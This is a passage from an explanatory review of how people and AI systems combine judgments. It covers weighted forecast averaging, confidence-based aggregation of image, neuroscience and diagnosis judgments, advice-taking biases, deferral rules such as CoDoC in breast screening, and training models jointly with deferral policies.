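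*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that the formula assumes unbiased forecasts, squared-error loss and weights that sum to one. If an AI always forecasts 10% too high, that bias must be removed before the formula is applied.

Teams also have to estimate the spreads and the correlation from past cases. Forecasters have found for decades that plain averages are hard to beat, much as Dawes found with equal weights in formulas. One reason, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), is that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. This is a serious problem with ten forecasters, whose errors have 55 variances and covariances to estimate, but it matters less with two judges of clearly different skill. In the example with a correlation of 0.2 and bell-shaped errors, weights estimated from only eight past cases do better on average than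 equal weights. If the two judges are equally accurate, though, equal weights are the best weights, and estimating them can only make the combined judgment less accurate.

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, ran an early test with real experts, combining managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the manager and the model in all five. On average it raised *R²*, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by 0.09 over the better of the two, a 16% improvement. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed weighting the model and manager 50/50, which avoids having to estimate weights.

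Goldberg's psychologists, by contrast, added almost nothing to the best formula, probably because they saw only the test scores it used. A manager may know things the database doesn't contain, such as a competitor's plans.

### Using confidence to combine choices

A formula can't average category labels such as "bear" and "oven". If it has only the two partners' votes on a yes-or-no question and gives each partner a fixed weight, it follows the same partner in every disagreement, so it can't be more accurate than that partner. To do better, it needs more information, such as how confident each partner is.

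Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a formula of this kind for classifying images. Their model assumes that the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every possible label, that the correct label tends to get a higher score, and that the two sets of scores are correlated. It gets the AI's scores directly from the AI's probabilities, and estimates the person's roughly from the label they choose and their confidence rating (low, medium or high). The model uses images with known answers to estimate how informative each set of scores is and how strongly the two are correlated. It then calculates the most probable label for each new image.

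The team tested this on 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and trucks, each distorted to four different degrees. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications, and five image classifiers labeled the same pictures. The participants did not see the classifiers' answers. The table shows the average accuracy of human-AI pairs on new images as the formula gets more information.

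| What the formula uses | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| The two choices | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Choices and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Choices and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, plus each judge's typical errors by category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

When the AI's confidence was unavailable, asking people how sure they were added five percentage points on the hardest images and took almost no extra effort.

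People and classifiers also made fairly different errors. On the least distorted images, the correlation between a person's hidden scores and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Adding a classifier that was less accurate than people could therefore help a person more than adding a second person. But a person paired with AlexNet, a weak classifier, did not always do better than two people.

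Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter standard for "complementarity" than usual: a human-AI pair must beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs, not just one person and one AI. They found that this happens only in a narrow band where the person and the AI perform at similar levels. A judge's ability here is the typical gap between the scores of right and wrong labels, relative to the noise. With correlations close to those in the experiment (0.33 between person and AI, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between AIs), their formulas imply that the person's ability must be between 0.72 and 1.27 times the AI's. To beat one person and one AI, the weaker partner's ability only has to be more than 0.33 times the stronger's. This is the same as the rule for averages, that the correlation must be lower than the ratio of the partners' skill.

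### A simpler formula

The Bayesian model is slow and hard to extend beyond two members. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced it with logistic regression. For a question with two options, the probability that the first is right is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_H x_H+\beta_A x_A)}}$$

where *x* is a member's confidence, with a plus sign if the member chose the first option and a minus sign if not. The β weights come from past cases, and each new member needs just one more term. Suppose β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.4 and β_A is 0.6, and both members rate their confidence from 1 to 3. If the person chooses the first option with confidence 3 and the AI chooses the second with confidence 1, the total is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the first option has a 65% chance of being right. With the confidence ratings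 reversed, the total is −1.4 and the chance falls to 20%. The AI has the greater weight, but the person wins the first disagreement.

Yáñez and colleagues tried the formula on BrainBench, a test in which experts and language models try to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results. They used 100 abstracts from 2023 that GPT-4 had altered. After exclusions, they had 503 judgments from 171 neuroscientists. The AIs were Llama 2 models of three sizes. Each model's answer was the version whose text it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

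The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. Pairing a model with a person also worked better than pairing it with a second model. In the 2024 preprint by Yáñez and colleagues, the neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when moderate and 82% when high. When the formula ignored confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one.

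Confidence made no such difference when the same researchers applied their formula to the distorted photographs. They attribute this to the classifiers giving high probabilities to most of their answers. Steyvers and colleagues had gained a lot from the classifiers' confidence on these photographs, so the value of confidence depends on how the formula uses it as well as on the AI.

The BrainBench result provides little evidence about teams in which the model is much stronger than the person. Yáñez and colleagues chose abstracts and models to keep the gap between human and model performance small, because they expected people to have less to contribute alongside a far better model.

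### Combining lists of diagnoses

Many real questions, such as what disease a patient has, have thousands of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written patient cases from an online platform. Physicians there had already submitted 40,762 responses to the cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five likely diagnoses for each case. Software translated all the diagnoses into a standard medical vocabulary, so different names for one disease counted as the same answer.

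Each member's first choice gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2, the third gets 1/3, and so on. The formula multiplies these points by the member's weight and adds them up for each option. Suppose the AI has a weight of 1 and lists A then B, while a physician with a weight of 0.7 lists only B. A gets 1 point and B gets 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so the physician, though less reliable, changes the result by backing the AI's second choice.

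Zöller and colleagues gave members more weight for being right on cases that others missed. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. Adding a physician improved all five models, although four of them were more accurate than the average physician. The best model improved the least. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

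According to the published percentages, the model that missed the fewest diagnoses left the correct one off its list in 34% of cases, and a typical physician did so in 49%. Both missed it in about 24%. Always choosing the better of the two lists would therefore have included the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, ten points more than the model alone. When the model and the physician both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they tended to choose different ones. Correct answers all support the same diagnosis, while wrong ones are spread across thousands of diseases. A yes-or-no question doesn't offer this advantage because it has only one wrong answer.

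Zöller and colleagues warn that the gains they measured are probably an upper bound for clinical practice. The platform's editors may favor instructive cases over the straightforward ones that doctors see most often. The models in the study are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so a physician may now have less to add.

### What gets lost in taking advice

Researchers usually study advice-taking by having a person make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

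$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 112 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Weights below 0 or above 1 are rare, perhaps less than 5% of cases, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025).

Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that people tend to trust their own opinion more than an adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The average ranged from 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality to 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

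These weights can reduce accuracy when the adviser is the better judge. In the sales example with a correlation of 0.2, a person who gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.39 has an error variance of 1.13. That is half the person's variance alone, 2.25, but still higher than the AI's, 1. The person would need to give the AI a weight above 0.47 to beat it, and the best weight is 0.74. Ordinary self-trust is therefore enough to produce augmentation without complementarity, the usual pattern in the pooled experiments.

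A person can also reach an average weight of 0.39 by adopting the AI's forecast outright 39% of the time and ignoring it otherwise. If they have no skill at telling when to adopt it, the variance is 1.76. This is worse than giving the AI's forecast a weight of 0.39 every time, because errors can cancel when forecasts are averaged but not when one is chosen. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that an earlier theoretical comparison found that averaging beat choosing in most situations.

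One explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Adding advisers does not solve the problem. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give roughly the same total weight to others' opinions whether there are two, four or eight of them, whereas a formula can give more weight to a larger group.

Showing the AI's answer first has a different drawback: people may anchor on it, keeping their own judgment close to the number they saw. Their errors then resemble the AI's. Without a record of what the person would have said independently, an organization can't measure how correlated the person's errors are with the AI's or decide how to weight the two judgments. Steyvers and Kumar report that asking people to answer before they see the advice improved decisions in some studies and made no difference in others.

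A formula can still recover some of the lost accuracy. If the person in the sales example answers first and then moves 39% of the way to the AI's forecast, averaging the revised answer equally with that forecast gives a variance of 0.82. This is almost the best possible, because the person's original opinion then counts for about 30% of the result, close to the ideal 26%.

It may be sensible to discount advice somewhat. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too easily can do serious harm. A person taking advice can also weigh the AI's reasons, as the ChatBench workers may have done with Llama's answers, while a formula that uses only answers and confidence ignores those reasons.

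### What a formula requires

Aggregation requires an independent human judgment on every case. A physician whose diagnosis goes into the formula has to study the whole case without the AI's help, so the hospital gains accuracy but saves no time.

The answers must also be comparable. Zöller and colleagues matched diagnoses to a standard vocabulary, but only 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models' matched exactly, and the rest had to be matched by similarity of meaning. No such vocabulary exists for legal briefs or treatment plans.

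Estimating good weights requires past cases with known outcomes. Most physicians on the platform had diagnosed too few cases for individual weights, so they all shared one weight regardless of skill. Equal weights still generally beat individual physicians and models, but learned weights usually did better. A hospital that replaces its AI with a new version has to collect new data, because the old weights were based on the previous version's performance.

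With three or more members, the points system can give the top rank to a diagnosis that no member ranked first, and it is unclear who should be responsible if that diagnosis is wrong. Steyvers and Kumar consider an outside formula unworkable when a person has to make the final decision. Zöller and colleagues propose showing the combined list to the physician in charge as a recommendation. This keeps one person accountable, but the formula's output becomes advice, which the physician may discount.

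## Dividing cases and steps between people and AI

Unlike aggregation, deferral requires human judgment on only some cases. A rule lets the AI decide the cases where it is likely to do better than a person, and a person decides the rest. Developers can train a model and its deferral rule together, but a hospital that buys diagnostic software can usually change only the workflow around it.

### The deferral rule

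To minimize errors, the rule should pass a case to the person whenever the person is less likely than the AI to get it wrong. This requires estimating both error rates for each kind of case. For example, a hospital could group 100 past cases by a calibrated AI's confidence and check how often a doctor was right in each group.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Gain per case from using the doctor |
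|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| 75% | 30 | 75% | 72% | −3 points |
| 55% | 20 | 55% | 70% | +15 points |

The AI alone scores 81 and the doctor alone about 80. If the doctor takes only the 20 cases in the last row, the team scores 84. A simpler rule would give the doctor every case where the AI's confidence is below the doctor's average accuracy. That would include the middle group and lower the team's score to 83, because the doctor does worse than usual on those cases too.

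A doctor with time for only 10 cases should take all of them from the last row, which brings the team to 82.5. If some cases take longer than others, the hospital should rank them by errors avoided per minute and assign them to the doctor in that order until the doctor's time runs out.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google that decides when an AI reading medical images should defer to a clinician. To set it up, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past patients. CoDoC then uses only the AI's score to decide whether a clinician should take the case.

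The hospital chooses a weight λ for sensitivity, the share of ill patients flagged, and gives 1 − λ to specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. When the AI flags an image, calling in a clinician changes the outcome only if the clinician would clear it. The best rule therefore defers a flagged image with score *z* when

$$(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\text{clear}\mid\text{healthy}) > \lambda\,f(z,\text{clear}\mid\text{ill})$$

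Here *f*(*z*, clear | healthy) is the relative frequency, among healthy patients, of scoring *z* and being cleared by the clinician. The left side counts the false alarms a clinician would remove, and the right side counts the ill patients a clinician would miss. The rule for images that the AI clears is symmetrical to this one.

Cancer is rare in screening, so these frequencies may be based on very few patients. CoDoC smooths them to avoid fitting chance patterns. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets, but it worked better than a direct search for the best cutoffs in a US dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

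Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women in UK breast screening. Two readers examine each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers flagged | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

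The last setting did at least as well as the readers on both measures and cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the rates in the table imply about 20%. The setting that found more cancers also produced more false alarms than the readers did, about 10 extra per 1,000 women without cancer. The researchers counted this rate as equivalent to the readers' because they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

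In chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, deferral with CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI products, but not for the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any rule based on those two products' scores could have worked. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted the ranges to the test data, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. Even this rule barely improved on the AI alone. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before it pays for human readers, although the check doesn't cover rules that use more than the score.

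Radiologists and the AI model differed more clearly in their strengths in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognizing early liver scarring. Dividing the patients between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74–92%.

### Who should hand over the cases

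A person can also choose which cases to give to the AI. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared this with letting the AI choose which cases to give to a person. Online workers and an image classifier both labeled the same 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible labels for each photograph.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
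| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People choose which images to pass to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI passes on images when its confidence is below 71.7% | 87.0% |
| Perfect selection | 89.9% |

The AI used the simpler rule from the hospital example, with average human accuracy as the cutoff, and achieved most of the possible gain. People who chose for themselves did not do significantly better than people working alone.

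In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues looked for the reason. Workers rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to pass every image rated below 4 to the AI, and for another group the computer did this automatically. The share of images passed to the AI rose from 13% to about 34% in both groups, so people were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, about the same as the AI alone.

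Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. Among images that most people got right, workers were more certain about the easier ones, but on harder images their certainty had no clear relation to difficulty. In a later experiment, showing workers the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image did not change how much they delegated or how accurate they were.

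Metaknowledge may not be the whole explanation, because workers were right more often when they were more certain. Workers without advice were right on 87% of the images they rated 4 and kept, but on only 43% of those they rated 1 and kept. If the workers under the automatic rule were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received. The images people handed over would then have been hard for the AI too, which limits the gain however well people judge their own ability.

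### Predicting how people use an AI's probabilities

CoDoC's rule comes from records of clinicians working without the AI. It cannot predict how they would do if they also saw the AI's probability. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this directly for yes-or-no questions. They define *V*(*x*) as the share of correct decisions people make when a calibrated AI reports a probability of *x* that the answer is yes. The AI alone would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so the AI should decide alone when

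$$V(x) < \max(x,\ 1-x)$$

The same curve can predict the effect of vaguer messages. Suppose half of a set of statements have a 40% chance of being true and half have a 60% chance, but people see "50%" for all of them. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people will be right as often as they are on any other statement labeled 50%, which is *V*(0.5). If the curve is convex (bends upward), the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) is at least *V*(0.5), so exact probabilities are best. The curve could bend the other way if a confident AI led people to stop checking for themselves.

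This assumption can fail when people and the AI share evidence. Suppose the AI correctly classifies half the statements in a set as true and half as false, with full confidence, but people see "50%" for all of them. People with the same evidence as the AI would get every one right, whereas they could only guess on statements where the AI's actual estimate was 50%.

In the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. People earned more for accurate answers, and they were right 73.5% of the time, against 73.3% for the AI alone. But the results differed greatly between cases. When the AI reported 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it reported less than 33% or more than 69%,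 they did worse than if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them on new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
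| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people without the AI, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

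Selective automation produced complementarity, beating the AI alone by 1.6 points when people saw its probabilities on the remaining statements. People who decided everything with the AI's help achieved only augmentation. Withholding the probabilities under selective automation lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The probabilities on the remaining statements are never far from 50%, so they give people little information. People averaged 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's help. Under selective automation, they averaged 20 seconds with the probabilities and 16 seconds without them, counting automated statements as zero.

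Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a formula combining the AI's probability with a person's own estimate for every statement could reach 75.3% accuracy. Selective automation was nearly as accurate and needed a human decision on fewer than half of the statements. The participants were amateurs and the AI dates from 2024. In a re-estimate with a 2026 model, the team's advantage over the AI alone nearly disappears.

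### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People did worse than a confident AI mainly because they were too sure of their own evidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, among people who see the AI's probability, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would raise it by only 0.1.

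An earlier study that they cite found the opposite pattern among radiologists, who gave their own evidence roughly the right weight (0.87 times the ideal) and the AI's far too little (0.26 times). The fact-checkers gave their own evidence 1.6 times the ideal weight and the AI's 0.8 times. Relative to the ideal, both groups favored their own evidence by a factor of two or more, but fact-checkers need to see how often their confident answers are wrong, while radiologists need reasons to give the AI's evidence more weight.

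Participants also worked less when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true was 100% than when the estimate was 50%. This did little harm overall. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI rated as probably false (below 25%), where people's own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

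### Limiting the choices

A person and an AI can also share the work within a single case. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested a system that removes unlikely answers and makes the person choose from the rest. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a bear, 30% a dog, 7% a cat and 3% an oven. With a cutoff of 10%, the person must answer "bear" or "dog".

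The system sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases with known answers to control how often the right answer stays on the list. If the right answer stays on the list in 95% of cases, the person is certain to be wrong in the other 5%, including cases they would have gotten right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is about limiting this harm. A higher cutoff makes the lists shorter and the choices easier, but removes the right answer more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best cutoff by testing different ones with real people.

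In their experiment, 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also give an answer outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) justifies the restriction on the grounds that people who can answer outside the list need to know when it is wrong. The workers in Fügener and colleagues' study had trouble with a similar judgment.

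*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In a game about fighting a wildfire, an AI agent rated the burning squares, and the player could act only on squares rated close to the best one. The number of squares allowed determined how control was divided, from full AI control with only the top square to full player control with all of them. The system used the results of earlier games to learn how much choice to allow. Among 1,600 participants, those with this help did about 30% better than those without it and just over 2% better than the AI agent alone.

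Limiting a person to the system's list of answers is riskier when the person knows something the system doesn't. In Meehl's example, a system with no record of the professor's broken leg might leave "stays home" off the list, and a person who knows about the leg could not give the right answer. The image experiment could not reveal this problem because the person and the classifier saw the same picture.

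### Putting the steps in order

When a person and an AI both work on a case, someone has to decide which goes first. A person who goes first isn't anchored by the AI's answer but saves no time, while a person who goes second can concentrate on checking that answer. A longer sequence of steps can give each member a different job.

Baek and colleagues tested such a chain in their stock-ordering experiment. A standard formula first proposes an order based on past demand. A language model then revises the proposal using the product description and the calendar. Finally, a person reads the model's recommendation and reasoning and places the order. The scores below are normalized profits.

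| Workflow | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then person | 0.466 |
| Formula, then language model | 0.482 |
| Formula, then language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Formula, then language model, then person | 0.534 |

The full chain of formula, language model and people beat the best alternative by about 11%. The formula is good at weighing the cost of running out of stock against the cost of storage. The language model could detect sudden changes in demand and use background facts, such as that swimwear is seasonal. People improved the results most when the model failed to detect that a shipment was missing.

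The sequence of the automated steps also matters. In 1,320 tests without people, the score was 0.538 when the language model revised the formula's order and 0.501 when the model estimated demand and the formula then calculated the order. Both arrangements beat the formula alone (0.445) and the model alone (0.494).

The person's role mattered just as much. People who could only give general guidance every four periods did not improve on the automated chain, perhaps because they could not stop a bad order before it went out. The classroom experiment had only 69 participants and three product histories, so the ranking could differ for other products.

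### What deferral does to the caseload

Under deferral, a doctor sees a different mix of patients from the one used to estimate the doctor's accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues reused decisions that clinicians had made while reading every scan. Fügener and colleagues had workers classify all 100 images, then used their answers only for the images the AI would have handed to them. Neither study shows how well people do when they receive only the difficult cases.

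Agarwal and colleagues gave people only the uncertain statements, and accuracy was close to the predictions. But each participant worked on only eight statements under each policy. A radiologist who sees only ambiguous scans for a year may tire or lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

People can also be given too little to do. In one version of CoDoC, a single reader would examine only about 15% of mammograms, and nobody would see the AI's confident mistakes on the rest. People may not catch many of these mistakes even if they are asked to review the confident decisions too, since the fact-checkers worked least when the AI was most certain.

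A deferral rule can also become outdated when the cases change. Fügener and colleagues blurred their images, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. Its confidence remained useful, though. Passing people the images it was less confident about still gave better accuracy than people or the AI alone, with a gain of up to nine points over the AI. CoDoC also beat both the AI and single readers in a US population where the AI's accuracy had fallen, but only after Dvijotham and colleagues retuned the rule with local cases.

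Retuning requires outcomes, which can take years to collect. The UK study followed women for 39 months to find out who had cancer. Retuning also requires human judgments on the kinds of cases the AI now decides alone. A hospital can keep collecting these judgments by sending a small random sample of the AI's confident cases to doctors without showing them the AI's answer.

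## Training models for the team and keeping their errors predictable

A deferral rule such as CoDoC's works with a model that is already trained. If developers can retrain the model, they can also optimize it for the team's results instead of its own accuracy. This can produce a different model, because the AI's errors matter less on cases that a person will handle anyway.

### Why the most accurate model may not be the best teammate

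Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who sees an AI's answer and confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving a case costs the person λ points of effort, and the person gets it right with probability *a*. If the AI is calibrated, the person does best by accepting any answer whose confidence *p* satisfies

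$$p \ge a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Suppose a correct decision earns one point and a wrong one loses one point. The person is always right but loses half a point for each case they solve themselves. They should then accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 75%. The table compares two calibrated AIs on 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | Broad model | Focused model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 40 | 60 |
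| Other cases | 60, with 70% confidence | 40, with 50% confidence |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 77% |
| Points, AI alone | 60 | 54 |
| Points, person alone | 50 | 50 |
| Points, team | 66 | 74 |

The focused model does no better than a coin toss on 40 cases, but this doesn't hurt the team because the person solves those cases anyway. The team gains because the person can leave 60 cases to the AI instead of 40. This gain depends on the person behaving as expected. If the person accepted every answer, the team would earn 54 points with the focused model and 60 with the broad one.

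Ordinary training counts errors equally whether or not a person would catch them, so it favors the model with the fewest errors overall. Bansal and colleagues instead trained linear models and small neural networks to maximize the team's expected payoff. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, repeat offending and hospital deaths. Expected payoff rose in 10 of 12 tests, but the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four real datasets with both kinds of model.

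Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the training loss and the final measure. The way they calculate expected payoff probably explains much of it. When the person accepts an answer, the calculation uses the probability the AI assigned to the correct answer, not whether the AI's answer was right. With the payoffs above, a correct answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.6 instead of 1, and a wrong one scores −0.6 instead of −1. A calibrated AI would therefore average 0.36 on such answers. That is less than the 0.5 the person earns by solving the cases, even though accepting the answers actually earns 0.6. Training on this score therefore leads the person to solve cases that would earn more if the AI's answer were accepted. On one credit dataset, the retrained linear model became unsure about every case, and the team's actual payoff fell from 0.575 points per case to 0.5,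 which is what the person earns alone.

Bansal and colleagues also searched simplified versions of the datasets for the linear model with the best actual payoff. On new cases, these models beat the most accurate ones by less than 0.01 points per case on the hospital and repeat-offending data, and did worse on both credit datasets. The clearest gain, about 0.07 points, came on a dataset the researchers built to illustrate the idea. The argument is sound, but these experiments give little reason to expect large gains in practice, and none involved real users.

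### Training a model and its deferral rule together

Developers can apply the same idea when the AI chooses which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if the AI passes case *i* to the person and 0 if it decides the case itself. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,L_{\text{AI},i} + s_i\,(L_{\text{human},i} + \gamma)\right]$$

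where γ is the cost of consulting the person. An older method, rejection learning, charges the same penalty for every case the AI passes on, so it ignores how well the person would do. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor even if the doctor were worse at detecting them than the model.

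Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal records and health insurance data, using simulated decision-makers who had a fact the model lacked. In one test, they flipped 30% of the decision-maker's answers for one group, either younger defendants or male patients, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best systems trained to defer still beat both, because they deferred more often on cases from the group where the decision-maker was reliable.

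Training a model to minimize its number of errors directly is difficult, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves that number unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust it. Developers therefore minimize a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it would produce the best possible classifier and deferral rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

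Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent surrogate for questions with any number of possible answers. They treat "defer" as one more answer, so the model's outputs for all the labels and for deferring add up to 1. If the correct label is *y*, the loss is

$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{human right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term applies only when the person is right, so the model learns to defer on cases similar to those the person labels correctly. Suppose a photograph has a 60% chance of showing a bear and a 40% chance of showing a dog, and the person has a 75% chance of labeling it correctly. The ideal outputs are these three numbers divided by their sum, 1.75, which gives 0.34 for "bear", 0.23 for "dog" and 0.43 for "defer". The model defers because that output is the largest. If the person had only a 50%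 chance of being right, the outputs would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the model would answer "bear".

Developers could instead train the classifier for accuracy, train another model to predict when the person is right, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be correct. With unlimited data and flexible models, this would also find the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how this approach can fail when the classifier is limited. Suppose it can only separate cases with a straight line, and two groups of cases need different lines. A classifier trained on all the cases may draw a line that fits neither group. If a person already handles one group well, the classifier should concentrate on the other.

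In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a modified loss that gave the classifier no reward for labeling cases the person got right. The original loss, the one the consistency proof covers, only matched separate training. Consistency guarantees little when the model is too simple to represent the best solution. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) therefore looks for losses that also guarantee training will find a combination of classifier and rule that makes no errors, if the model can represent one.

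Joint training also needs less data, because it trains one network instead of two. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of ten categories, it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag then simulated a more realistic expert by drawing answers at random from those of real crowdworkers.

| | Team's accuracy | Images the AI decided | AI's accuracy on those |
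|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Separate training | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

Working alone, the simulated crowdworker was right 95.2% of the time, and only joint training improved on that. Joint training required the person to label 48% of the images instead of 21%, which is more than twice as much work.

A team can also treat groups less equally than either member does alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often an AI, a simulated person and teams of the two wrongly flagged tweets as offensive. The error rate was higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, by 23 percentage points for the AI, 3 for the simulated person and 45 for a team built by separate training. Joint training did not significantly reduce the team's gap.

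### Why larger models gain less

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, train the AI on a blend of its own answer and one that a person gave earlier. Their loss for each case is

$$\ell\big(y,\; q\,h + (1-q)\,m\big) + c\,q$$

where *y* is the correct answer, *h* the person's recorded answer, *m* the AI's probabilities, *q* the weight on the person and *c* the cost of asking. When *q* is close to 1, the AI's own answer barely affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases it will decide alone. In use, the system asks the person if *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) times the AI's highest probability. If *q* is 0.4, the system would decide alone with 90% confidence but ask for help with 50%.

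Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on two tasks. In one, volunteers and AIs sorted galaxies into five classes. In the other, pathologists and AIs looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The next table covers a related version of the method, which queries the person when it estimates that their answer would improve the decision by more than the penalty for querying. The loss combines errors and this penalty.

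| Task | Size of network | Average reduction in loss from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% |
| Cancer | One layer | 4.5% |
| Cancer | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% |
| Cancer | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

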